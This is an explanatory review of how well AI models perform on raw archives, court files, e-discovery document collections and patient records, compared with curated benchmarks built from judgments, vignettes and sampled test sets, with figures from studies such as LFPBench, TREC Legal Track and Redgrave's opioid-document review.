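Newer models do better in archives. In Claude Code, the SlackBench score rose from 42% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 56% with Opus 4.7 and 73% with Opus 5.5. In OpenAI's Codex, it rose from 37% with GPT-5.4 to 60% with GPT-6 Astra. Of the four task types, questions with no valid answer improved most, by 54 points for the Claude models and 33 for the GPT models, compared with 19 and 11 on search tasks. *Era by Eon* (2026), a small test with eight questions about a company, some of which depend on a remark made during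 a call, also found a wide spread between models. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in 18 of 24 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 13, while none of the other four models was right in more than six.

Higher scores don't necessarily mean that models lose less from having to search, because a model that has improved at everything would also score higher if someone handed it the right messages. Neither of these tests includes that condition. The data room test does, and its results are mildly encouraging. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the most from having to search (17.8 points), while the other five models lost between 4.1 and 13.0. It is also the only one of the six that took part in the OfficeQA Pro tests in March. This is a hint at most, because it rests on one older model and 41 questions.

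MExAS is less encouraging, because the GPT models it tested are among the newest and still missed about half of the matches in the full collections. Claude Opus 5.5 largely avoided that decline by having far more text read, at almost nine times the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol. Where accuracy holds up, some of the added difficulty may show up as higher cost. In the data room, each correct answer from GPT-5.6 Sol cost 6.7 times as much with the whole folder as with the right documents, although its accuracy fell by only 4.1 points.

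## What do published court judgments leave out?

In a trial without a jury, each side presents documents and witnesses and challenges the other's. When the evidence conflicts, the judge decides what to believe and settles what happened, then applies the law to those facts and rules on the claims. The published judgment sets out the facts and the ruling, but its facts section consists mainly of what the ruling needs. This makes it easy to turn a judgment into a test item, with the facts as the question and the ruling as the answer key. But someone deciding whether to sue has only the claims and some of the evidence.

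### When did the restaurant move out?

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Chinese landlord who sued a restaurant for 142,082 yuan in unpaid rent, fees, withdrawn discounts and penalties. The landlord submitted the lease and a notice about closing the premises, to show that the restaurant had still not left on 7 July 2023. The restaurant submitted its application to close, which gave 31 May as the move-out date, and a chat with one of the landlord's managers. It said the chat proved that it had closed on 31 May. If so, it might owe nothing for June.

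The judge relied on the chat that the restaurant itself had submitted to find that it had not moved out before 7 July and owed rent for June. In the facts section, the message in that chat appears as a formal request to move out on 31 May, which doesn't prove that anybody left. The court upheld part of the landlord's claim and awarded 35,752 yuan. Someone who starts from the facts section doesn't have to work out what the chat proves, because the judge has already done so.

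### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

The large literature on "legal judgment prediction" is mostly based on judgments like this one. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers from the previous ten years and found that only 12, about 7%, used data suitable for predicting a decision. They could not tell for three others because the data were private.

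They draw on an earlier distinction between three tasks. *Identifying* an outcome means finding the ruling in the full text of a judgment. *Categorising* means sorting finished judgments by outcome using other parts of the text, such as the facts section. *Forecasting* means working out a future ruling from material that exists before the court decides. Benchmark builders need identification to produce answer keys. But a lawyer can read the outcome of a decided case in the judgment, and most of the papers categorised decided cases while presenting this as prediction.

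Many papers in the survey report scores above 90%, including one of 99% for French courts, whereas those with suitable data report between 56% and 79%. These scores come from different courts and measures, so they are only a rough guide. Medvedeva and others made a closer comparison using cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained models on the facts in final judgments and on summaries that the court had published soon after receiving the applications. The best model's F1 was 0.92 with the final judgments and 0.64 with the earlier summaries.

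Some of that drop may be due to missing information rather than leakage, since an early summary can omit facts that later matter. Both are part of the difficulty for someone who needs a forecast. The court's staff prepare the summaries from the application, so even these aren't fully raw. They do so only for some of the applications the court accepts, so a person deciding whether to apply doesn't have one.

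Benchmark builders still rely on finished judgments. *LegalScope* (November 2026) includes "real-case" questions that its builders rewrote from 56 concluded Chinese judgments. They state that the label refers to where the questions come from, and that models don't have to reason over complete case files.

### Phrases that give away the result

When a judge writes that a worker "failed to" show something, the phrase usually reveals who won. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured how much such phrases contribute to scores in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*. They used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Their models received a brief description of each claim and an AI-written summary of the facts. The AI was told to leave out the outcome, but at least one of two legal experts still saw signs of it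 in 26% of the test claims.

The team's main model, a simple one that looked for three-word phrases, scored 62.3 out of 100 on F1 averaged over three outcomes (win, loss and other). Doctoral students specialising in employment law scored about 51 with the same summaries. An AI model then picked out 200 of the 5,000 phrases that seemed to reveal the result. A new model trained on those 200 phrases alone scored 56.1, which suggests that leakage explains most of the performance. But when the team trained the model again on only the other phrases, it scored 61.6, almost the original score. Both results are possible because the remaining text contains much of the same information in other words.

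The list of phrases is also unreliable. Two legal reviewers agreed on 73% of a sample of 30, and the AI model agreed with one of them, a law professor, on only 53%. Watson and colleagues give "unauthorised deduction from" as an example of leakage, but it looks like the beginning of "unauthorised deduction from wages", a common type of claim, and a worker knows the type of claim before the hearing. Removing phrases also can't restore facts that the judge left out as irrelevant. The experiment shows that a model can do without the most obvious giveaways, but not that it would do as well on the original claim forms, which researchers can rarely obtain.

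### The same claims from facts and from evidence

For LFPBench, the benchmark that includes the lease dispute, Liu and colleagues collected 100 judgments for each of ten types of civil case in China. Three legal experts excluded those that described the evidence too vaguely, which left 657 cases with 1,630 claims. For each claim, a model had to predict whether the court had upheld it fully, upheld it partly or rejected it. Along with the claims, the team gave the model either the facts the judge had established, a list of the evidence, or the evidence together with facts the model had first inferred from it.

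| Model | Established facts | Evidence only | Evidence and inferred facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.4% | 50.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.5% | 45.1% | 48.1% |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.2% | 40.3% | 40.5% |

The two best models scored between five and six points lower when they had to work from the evidence. Llama's score did not drop, but it was already close to the 38.7% that a model would get by answering "fully upheld" for every claim. Two small models specialised in law scored below 38.7% with every form of input.

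Inferring the facts first recovered 38.5% of the average loss for the four models in the table, but most of that recovery came from Qwen. GPT-4o gained 0.8 points, or about 13 claims, which could be chance.

Established facts helped more where the defendant had submitted no evidence than where both sides had, as in the lease dispute. GPT-4o gained 11.2 points from them in the first group and 1.1 in the second, and Claude 3.5 gained 6.9 and 4.9. Perhaps a model can't tell from one side's list of evidence what the judge didn't believe. Most models did worse on cases with evidence from both sides, whatever the input, and GPT-4o was right on only 52.0% of those claims even with the judge's facts.

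The order of the evidence also affected the models' predictions. When Liu and colleagues put the defendant's evidence last, Claude 3.5 was right on 49.6% of claims in cases with evidence from both sides. When they put the plaintiff's evidence last, it was right on 39.8% and hardly ever predicted that the plaintiff would lose outright. This 9.8-point difference is larger than the drop in accuracy from removing the judge's facts.

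The loss of five or six points may understate the real loss, because the evidence lists are curated. The team used GPT-4o to extract them from the judgments, where the court had already reduced each document to a short description. The experts had also excluded the vaguest cases before the extraction. The scoring is coarse too. In the lease dispute, the landlord was claiming rent and fees from January onwards, so a model that believed the restaurant had left in May would probably still have reached the right answer, "upheld in part".

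But a short description can also make a case harder. Liu and colleagues point out that the judgments omit many details of the original evidence. The list for the lease dispute includes what the restaurant said the chat proved, but not the chat itself. A lawyer who read the messages might have seen that they would help the landlord. A real case file would give a model more evidence, but also much more to read and no guarantee that anyone had described it accurately.

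### Starting from the client's account

The models in LFPBench date from 2024. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a repeat with recent models, though it uses clients' accounts instead of evidence lists. The team turned each of 432 Chinese civil judgments into two imaginary consultations between a client and a lawyer, one with all the facts the dispute depended on and one with some of them missing. Models then predicted the ruling on each claim from the incomplete account, from the same account after up to three rounds of questions to a simulated client, and from the complete account. The scores measure agreement with the court, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Confusing a full win with a dismissal lowers the score more than confusing either with a partial win.

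| Model | Incomplete account | After questions | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Asking questions recovered between a quarter and two fifths of what these three models had lost. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 after asking questions that brought out the missing facts, but only 0.386 after asking questions that didn't, which is worse than if it had asked nothing.

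These losses are probably larger than they would be with ordinary clients, because legal experts checked that each omission made a definite answer impossible. Real clients do leave out important facts, though. Zhang, Li and colleagues showed 16 students the facts of real cases for two minutes and asked them to write to a legal adviser from memory. Law students included 87% of the key details and the other students 68%, in messages of similar length. The complete accounts also have an advantage over anything a client could write, because their facts come from the judgment, and even a client who tells a lawyer everything doesn't know which parts a judge will accept.

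For *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), legal experts went through 461 Chinese and American court opinions and wrote down each important fact twice, once as the client believed it and once as it stood in the court's record. They marked 3,800 of the 5,532 facts (69%) as disputed. The researchers had chosen opinions that discussed both sides' claims in detail, so this share may not be typical.

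A model had up to ten turns to interview a simulated client who believed their own version of the facts. It then wrote a memo, which AI judges compared with the court's version. GPT-5.5, the best of 26 models, mentioned 84% of the facts but scored only 0.562 out of 1 for its legal reasoning. One common failure was accepting the client's version and building a case on it. The models were never tested with the court's version, so this score doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the interview.

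*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks where the right advice is not to sue. Its 850 questions are based on edited judgments, consultation records and cases from law firms. To make the material more realistic, legal experts added vague requests, emotional remarks and misused legal terms, and left out some facts. GPT-5.2 scored highest overall of 24 models, at 69.7%.

In 40 of the tasks, the model had to draft a court document from a client's disorganised story. Most models did worse when writing for plaintiffs than for defendants. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56.5% for plaintiffs and 68.0% for defendants, though with so few tasks the exact difference is uncertain. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to "blind compliance", such as drafting a lawsuit for a client who has no right to bring it, or addressing it to the wrong court. Collections of judgments are a poor source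 of such cases, because a client whose lawyer talks them out of suing never gets a judgment.

### When the recording is better than the description

In one recent test, a written description was harder to use than the original evidence. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries in which the authorities had released recordings or footage. Models received audio, still images, written evidence, background, and a selection of statutes and earlier cases, but not the charge. In the 128 test cases, GPT-5.6 named the right charge in 89% and the exact sentence in 85%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, named the right charge in 48%.

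Tu and colleagues also built an agent that uses the Qwen model to establish each element of an offence separately before choosing a charge. It chose the right charge in 79% of cases. When the team replaced the audio with a written description, that figure fell to 58%, and the average of the agent's four scores fell by 24 points. Presumably the descriptions left out details that mattered, much as the evidence list in the lease dispute left out the chat.

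The cases are still far from what an investigator starts with. The team reconstructed some of the background and selected the possible statutes. An 85% success rate on exact sentences is also surprisingly high, since courts can usually choose from a range. The participants' names were changed, but a model may still recognise a case that was in the news.

### Forecasts from the court file

Courts also keep the documents that parties file and the orders that judges issue before the judgment. For *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) collected 835,190 of these records from 102,721 civil cases in 12 American states. At each document, their model estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was already on file. They trained it on the earliest 80% of cases and tested it on the rest. They also removed the document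 that recorded the outcome and everything else filed on or after its date.

The model predicted the outcome correctly at 61% of the documents in the test cases, while always predicting "settlement" would have been right at 45%. When it gave a win more than a 90% chance, it was right 97% of the time, and for losses the figure was 95%, but it made such confident forecasts at only about one document in twenty. The most useful predictor was how often plaintiffs had won similar earlier cases. Adding details of the facts, the judge and the law firms raised overall accuracy from 58% to 61% but did not improve it in the most uncertain cases.

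One would expect forecasts to become sharper as a case goes on. To test this, Lera and colleagues measured the uncertainty of each forecast by its entropy,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃),

where the three p's are the chances of a win, a loss and a settlement. H is zero if one outcome is certain and about 1.10 if all three are equally likely. A forecast of 70%, 20% and 10% gives 0.80. Among cases of the same length, the average stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 from the first documents to the last. Cases that would turn out to be long were already harder to predict at the start, and further filings didn't make them clearer on average.

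A lawyer can still learn things during a lawsuit, because the parties have evidence and settlement offers that never enter the public file. The forecasting model was also a conventional statistical one that used 98 measurements of each case. A current language model reading the documents themselves might do better than 61%.

About a third of the cases in the collection ended in a settlement. A benchmark built from judgments omits these, although the possibility of settling is one of the main reasons a litigant would want a forecast. Even with the court file, the answer key is sometimes wrong, because some settlements appear on file only as a dismissal, and Lera and colleagues had to count those as losses for the plaintiff.

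## What has e-discovery learned from testing on unsorted documents?

Before a judge rules on an American civil case, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. Lawyers call this discovery, or e-discovery when the documents are electronic. One side might ask for every message about the shredding of records. Documents that match the request are *responsive*, and the side holding the files must find all of them among emails, drafts and attachments that nobody has sorted for the purpose. In a large lawsuit, that can mean searching from one million to more than 100 million items, according to *Beyond the Bar*, by Omrani, Yang and colleagues.

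Traditionally, teams of junior or contract lawyers read the documents one by one, following instructions from the senior lawyers on the case. In *technology-assisted review*, software uses the lawyers' decisions on some documents to predict which of the others are responsive. Lawyers may train the software first and then let it sort the rest, or the software may keep learning while they work and put the most promising documents first. Generative AI tools don't need these examples, because they compare each document with written instructions much like those given to the human team.

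A lawyer has to tell the court that the document search was reasonable, which is hard without some idea of what it missed. Researchers have therefore been measuring recall on large, unsorted collections for about 40 years.

### Satisfied lawyers and missing documents

Blair and Maron (1985) gave an early warning in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. They tested an IBM search program on almost 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) from the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. Two of the defence lawyers wrote requests for information, and two paralegals searched by keyword. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, defined as including at least 75% of the relevant documents.

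Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. The lawyers could see that most of the documents they received were relevant, but not how many relevant documents the search had missed. To estimate that number, Blair and Maron drew random samples from parts of the collection that seemed likely to contain more relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they weren't ordinary search results. Since the rest of the collection went unchecked, true recall may have been lower than 20%.

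The main problem was that people describe the same thing in different words. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, but employees who might have been to blame called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with the remark that everybody knew why they were there. In another search, a device the lawyers called "trap correction" appeared under four other names, including "Roman circle method" and "air truck". Tracing those names took more than 40 hours, and Blair and Maron stopped only because they ran out of time.

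The size of the collection made this worse. Many single words matched more than 10,000 documents, so the paralegals had to add more words to get a list short enough to read. Suppose a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of a word that appears in 70% of the relevant documents. Searching for that word will find 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the relevant documents on average. If the searcher also requires a second word, with a 50% chance of thinking of it and 60% of the relevant documents containing it, the expected share drops to 0.42 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%. Earlier experiments had been much more encouraging, but they used collections of fewer than 800 documents, where a searcher seldom needs a second word.

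This result comes from one lawsuit and a keyword program from the 1980s. A language model that reads the minutes of that meeting may well understand what they are about. But an agent that uses keywords or rules to decide what to read can still fail in the same way, as the GPT models did in MExAS.

### Half a million Enron emails

From 2006 to 2011, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted the TREC Legal Track, a yearly trial of search methods for e-discovery. In *An Uncommon Task*, Delgado, Barocas and Levy (2022) attribute the track's influence on legal practice partly to the organisers' refusal to simplify the task. Teams from universities and companies acted as reviewers working for a senior lawyer, the "Topic Authority". They could question this lawyer for up to ten hours about which documents counted as responsive.

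*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes the year the trial moved to corporate email. The collection held 569,034 messages from about 150 employees of the energy company Enron. It wasn't completely raw, because Enron had already selected these emails for a federal regulator and the organisers had removed duplicates. However, nobody had chosen the emails to suit the trial's seven requests, which came from an imaginary lawsuit.

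For five of the requests, between 0.3% and 1.5% of the emails were responsive. The table shows the entry with the highest F1 and the entry with the lowest precision for each of these requests.

| Subject of the request | Responsive | Best entry: recall, precision | Least precise entry: recall, precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 0.3% | 78%, 91% | 17%, 12% |
| Deals under a certain accounting rule | 0.7% | 67%, 88% | 58%, 66% |
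| Whether Enron would meet its forecasts | 0.3% | 87%, 69% | 59%, 11% |
| Keeping or destroying documents | 0.6% | 76%, 84% | 31%, 8% |
| Fantasy football and gambling | 1.5% | 76%, 91% | 54%, 18% |

The sixth request matched 4.7% of the emails, and no entry did as well on it as the best entries in the table. The organisers considered the results for the seventh unreliable.

These figures are estimates, because nobody could read half a million emails for every request. The organisers sampled 2,729 to 3,975 emails per request, and law students and professional reviewers judged them. Teams could then appeal to the Topic Authority if they thought a judgment was wrong, and they won at least 70% of the appeals in every set. One reviewer, who had apparently misunderstood the assignment, marked 64% of a batch as responsive, while the other batches for that request averaged 9%.

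Appeals probably widened the differences between teams. The teams with the best entries appealed 56% to 98% of the judgments that went against them, whereas four of the five teams in the last column appealed almost none. Some of the errors counted against those four may therefore have been reviewers' mistakes. Hedin and colleagues point out that cause and effect are hard to separate, since a team that understood what the Topic Authority wanted would both search better and know which judgments to challenge.

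To save work, lawyers often search only the mailboxes of people who seem likely to have relevant material. The company ZL Technologies tested this practice on the request about forecasts and found 3% of the responsive emails, compared with 18% when it searched every mailbox. Both results are poor and come from a single request, but they show that narrowing the collection can exclude much of the evidence before the main search begins.

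The trial also gave lawyers reason to doubt that reading everything was the safest method. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, concluded that two of the teams had done better with software than the trial's own reviewers would have done by reading the whole collection. Both authors had ties to the trial. Cormack's university, Waterloo, had entered it, and Grossman had been the Topic Authority for the request about destroying documents.

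### Generative AI against a team of 24

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of generative AI with an ordinary managed review. It used 45,004 documents from the drug maker Mallinckrodt, part of a public archive on the opioid industry. Keeling explains in *Results Are In* that a document was responsive only if it contained evidence that somebody had complied with, violated or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so a mention of opioid sales was not enough.

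For the AI review, a lawyer spent 18 hours on a workflow built around aiR, a generative AI tool from the software company Relativity, and aiR then labelled every document. For the managed review, 24 people worked a total of 1,123 hours over seven business days. They used older Relativity software that learned from their decisions and put the documents most likely to be relevant first. The team came from the review company Cimplifi, whose *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) states that the reviewers did not know they were part of a study.

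An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results, and marked 73 as responsive. The published rates imply the counts below, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| In the sample of 1,000 | Generative AI | Managed review |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as responsive | 224 | 120 |
| Correctly, according to the expert | 64 | 47 |
| Wrongly, according to the expert | 160 | 73 |
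| Responsive documents missed | 9 | 26 |
| Recall | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |

The AI missed about a third as many responsive documents as the managed review but produced more than twice as many false alarms. The difference in recall is large enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain it, but the difference in precision is less certain.

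Keeling puts the saving in human hours at 98%, but that excludes any time spent reading the documents the AI flagged. If the AI flagged 224 of every 1,000 documents, it flagged about 10,000 in the whole collection. At the managed team's pace, reading those would take another 250 to 330 hours and reduce the saving to between 69% and 76%. Keeling acknowledges that the AI's tendency to flag more documents could mean more human review, and considers this worthwhile when missing a document is the greater risk.

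The people reporting this result have an interest in it. Keeling is a co-managing partner of Redgrave, which advises companies on e-discovery, and he published his account on Relativity's blog. Relativity's *Putting Gen AI to the Test* uses the 98% figure to advertise the product. But Redgrave also gave its data to two critics, who reached a different conclusion.

### Did the two methods do the same job?

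Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that the two methods were used for different tasks. In the managed review, people read the 34,409 documents that the software selected and decided which were responsive, whereas nobody checked the documents selected in the AI review. Cormack and Grossman therefore compared both tools' recall with and without human reviewers making the final decision.

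| Who makes the final decision | Recall, generative AI | Recall, older software |
|---|---|---|
| The human reviewers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software alone | 88% | 97.2% |

Cormack and Grossman conclude that the AI was no better than the older software in either role. Neither row is a very good test of that. In the first row, the reviewers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no tool could have reached a recall much above 65%. In the second, the older software reached 97.2% recall by selecting 76% of the collection, which implies a precision of only about 9%. The AI selected about 22% of the collection. Cormack and Grossman themselves expect that using the older software this way would usually cost too much.

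Their figures are more useful for locating the managed review's mistakes. If the software had a recall of 97.2%, it passed about 71 of the sample's 73 responsive documents to the reviewers and missed about two. The reviewers accepted 47 of those they were passed and rejected the other 24 or so. Redgrave compared two complete ways of working, which is the comparison a client choosing between them needs. But the managed review fell short mainly because its reviewers disagreed with the expert, and a different team might have scored quite differently with the same software.

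Cormack and Grossman also tested software they had designed themselves, so they too have a stake in the outcome. The software learned from 2,000 of the human reviewers' decisions and roughly matched the AI's results. Once the documents were in a suitable format, it trained and ran in eight seconds on an ordinary computer. Cormack and Grossman could not compare costs because Relativity declined to give them a price for heavy use of its tool.

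They also doubt that the results apply to other cases. The 45,004 documents are a small, non-random part of a collection of 1.4 million. Redgrave had aimed for a set in which 20% to 25% were responsive, so even this unusually realistic test involved some selection of documents. The opioid lawsuits were widely reported, and a language model may have been trained on more text about them than about an obscure commercial dispute.

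### How often do reviewers agree?

Another qualified lawyer would have judged some documents differently from the expert whose judgments both sides treat as the answer key. Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers by their *overlap*, the number of documents that both mark as responsive divided by the number that at least one of them marks. In Redgrave's sample, the managed review and the expert marked 47 of the same documents, and at least one of them marked 146, so the overlap was 0.32.

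That figure is normal for this kind of work. Cormack and Grossman list earlier comparisons between professional reviewers, with overlaps from 0.16 to 0.35. Even when a single archivist judged the same documents twice, the two sets of judgments had overlaps of only 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the category.

Overlap also has a simple relationship to F1, if we treat one reviewer as the answer key and grade the other:

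F1 = 2 × overlap / (1 + overlap).

An overlap of 0.35 gives an F1 of 52%. A system that scores 52% against one expert may therefore agree with that expert about as well as a second professional would.

The AI's overlap with the expert depended on which documents Redgrave counted as relevant. To reach a recall of 88%, Redgrave had to include documents that the AI had labelled as marginal or had failed to process. The overlap was then 0.28, slightly lower than the managed review's. It rose to 0.42 when Redgrave counted only the firmer labels, so on this sample the AI's more confident judgments matched the expert's better than the human team's did.

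After the blind reading, Redgrave showed the expert 151 documents that he had rejected and the AI had flagged, along with the AI's reasons. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*, moved another six to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had originally missed 10 of 83 responsive documents, or 12%. The AI's recall would rise to 89% and its precision to 33%.

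Keeling presents this as evidence that the AI can help experts find documents they overlooked. Cameron, a legal technology analyst, replies that nobody knows whether the AI corrected the expert or merely persuaded him. No second expert judged the changes. Nobody used the AI's reasons to try to persuade him to reject documents he had accepted, so the ten changes could only make the AI look better.

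This makes it harder to interpret an earlier and more impressive result. In 2024, Omrani and colleagues, who worked for Relativity and Redgrave Data, tested GPT-4 on 133,638 documents from a live lawsuit and estimated its recall at 96% and its precision at 60%. The senior lawyers who wrote the answer key could see GPT-4's output while writing it. Omrani and colleagues defend this as the way senior lawyers normally work, but it may have biased the answer key towards GPT-4's answers.

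### Precision in a larger pile

Keeling attributes the AI's low precision partly to the small share of responsive documents in the collection, and the published figures allow an estimate of that effect. In Redgrave's sample, the AI wrongly flagged 160 of the 927 documents that weren't responsive, a false-positive rate of about 17%. If p is prevalence, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

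precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f).

The table keeps the AI's recall at 87.7% and its false-positive rate at 17.3%, and changes only the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Responsive, out of 10,000 | Found | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,384 | 863 | 84% |
| 7.3%, as in Redgrave's sample | 730 | 640 | 1,600 | 29% |
| 0.6%, as in some TREC requests | 60 | 53 | 1,716 | 3% |

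At a prevalence of 0.6%, a lawyer would have to read more than 30 flagged documents to find each responsive one.

The last row is a poor forecast, though, because error rates do not stay fixed from one collection to another. On the five TREC requests with the lowest prevalence, the best entries had a precision of 69% to 91%. For the request about destroying documents, where 0.6% of the emails were responsive, a company called H5 submitted 2,919 emails, of which about 455 were wrong. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, some 200 times lower than the AI's in Redgrave's sample. Even the least precise entry for that request wrongly flagged only about 2% of the non-responsive emails. (Hedin works for H5 but had no part in its entry.)

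One likely reason is that most emails in a company's mailboxes are easy to rule out. Someone looking for messages about shredding can quickly dismiss lunch plans and football scores, whereas a set of documents chosen from an opioid archive probably contains many that are almost responsive. The TREC requests were also for documents about a subject, and it is usually easier to judge what a document is about than whether somebody recklessly disregarded a federal rule. A team that knows responsive documents are rare can also require stronger evidence before flagging one, though it will then miss more of them.

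A larger and less selected collection therefore affects precision in two opposite ways. It has more non-responsive documents for each responsive one, but a larger share of the non-responsive documents may be easy to reject. For the AI to keep its precision of 29% at a prevalence of 0.6%, its false-positive rate would have to fall from 17% to about 1.3%. Redgrave's sample can't show whether that would happen in the full collection of 1.4 million Mallinckrodt documents.

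### Checking the discarded pile

A live case has no answer key for the whole collection, so lawyers estimate recall from samples. In *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, recommend drawing a random sample from all the documents under review. They say a qualified lawyer should judge the sample without knowing what the software or the review team decided, and the result should include a confidence interval.

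Another common check is an *elusion test*, in which lawyers take a random sample only from the documents they have discarded. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are in fact responsive. It leads to an estimate of recall:

recall = responsive documents found / (responsive documents found + elusion × number discarded).

Elusion is almost always low when few documents are responsive, even if the review missed many of them. In Redgrave's comparison, it was 1% for the AI and 3% for the managed review. For every 1,000 documents, the managed review discarded 880, and 26 of those (3%) were responsive. It found only 47 responsive documents, so its recall was about 64%. If the lawyers had discarded the entire collection unread, elusion would have been only 7.3%.

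Ahmadia and colleagues work through an example with 500,000 documents, about 10,000 of them responsive. A review discards 491,500 documents, and lawyers find ten responsive ones in a random sample of 1,500 of those. This rate, called elusion, is 0.67%, which implies about 3,300 missed documents and a recall of 67%. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 41% to 83%. The uncertainty is actually greater, because the calculation treats the 10,000 as known when it also comes from a sample.

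Even when a random sample contains no responsive documents, the set it was drawn from may still contain many. By a rule of thumb known as the rule of three, if a random sample of *n* documents contains no responsive ones, the true share is probably no higher than 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A sample of 300 with none is therefore consistent with an elusion of up to 1%. In the example, that would be 4,915 documents, almost half of what the lawyers were looking for.

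An elusion test can also miss the mistakes entirely. According to Cameron, the managed review checked itself with a standard sample of the documents it had set aside, which indicated a recall of 100%, while the expert's sample indicated 64%. He explains that when a reviewer wrongly rejects a document, it drops out of the review and trains the software to reject others like it, and the usual check can't detect this. Cormack and Grossman's figures support the first part of his explanation. Nearly all of the missed documents were ones the reviewers had already read, so a search of the unread documents would have found almost none of the errors.

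To catch such mistakes, the sample has to include documents people have already judged, and someone outside the review team has to judge them again. Redgrave's expert did this for 1,000 documents. Only 73 were responsive, so the estimate of the managed review's recall could still be off by about 12 points in either direction.

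## Do results from written-up medical cases hold on patient records?

Nurses, doctors, laboratories and billing staff all add to a hospital record for their own purposes, and nobody arranges it to lead to a diagnosis, as a writer would for a published case. Yet most tests of AI models in medicine use exam questions or vignettes, which are short case descriptions written for teaching or testing. Two studies of real patients, both from the same Boston hospital, reached opposite conclusions about whether models can match doctors.

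### A case report and a chart

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes difficult cases that researchers have used to test diagnostic software since the 1950s. In one from 2022, doctors investigating a 48-year-old woman's abdominal pain found lesions in her lungs and liver. She had Langerhans-cell histiocytosis, a rare disease in which immune cells build up and damage organs. *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Reese, Danis and colleagues, 2024) describes the style of these reports as "almost literary" and estimates that writing one from ordinary notes, laboratory results and scans would take many hours, if not days.

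A patient's chart is much less orderly than a written-up case. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* that templates and copy-paste functions fill clinical notes with repeated and unnecessary text. Patients also tend to have several problems at once. The team looked for 29 conditions in 200 discharge notes from Boston, and its counts imply that the average patient had about five of them.

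Records have gaps too. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, found many when they built a test from the records of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Millions of laboratory results in the database had no link to any hospital stay, so the team matched them by patient and time. Essential procedures, including surgery, were often missing from the procedures table and appeared only in the doctors' free text. Billing codes can also conflict with the notes because they often leave out a patient's secondary diagnoses.

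Even a benchmark item labelled "patient note" can read like a vignette. Stanford HAI's *Holistic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Medical Applications* gives an example in which a model must calculate a 70-year-old man's HAS-BLED score, a measure of the risk of serious bleeding. The note mentions his high blood pressure, unstable clotting tests, earlier bleed and normal liver tests, and adds that he takes no aspirin and drinks no alcohol. These facts cover most of the score's checklist, and the note includes almost nothing else. In a chart, they might be spread over years of visits, and his aspirin use might be missing because nobody asked about it.

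### How many evaluations use real patients?

The usual figure for the share of medical studies of large language models that test them on real patient data is 5%. It comes from *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found a higher share among 4,609 studies published up to September 2025.

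| Kind of test | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |

Some of the increase may come from different definitions, and the newer review used AI models to help sort the studies. But reviews of single specialties give similar figures. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found real patient data in 24% of 187 studies, and *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found it in 32% of 31. Only 19 of the 1,048 studies with real data were prospective randomised trials, which randomly assign who gets the new method and then follow what happens to patients.

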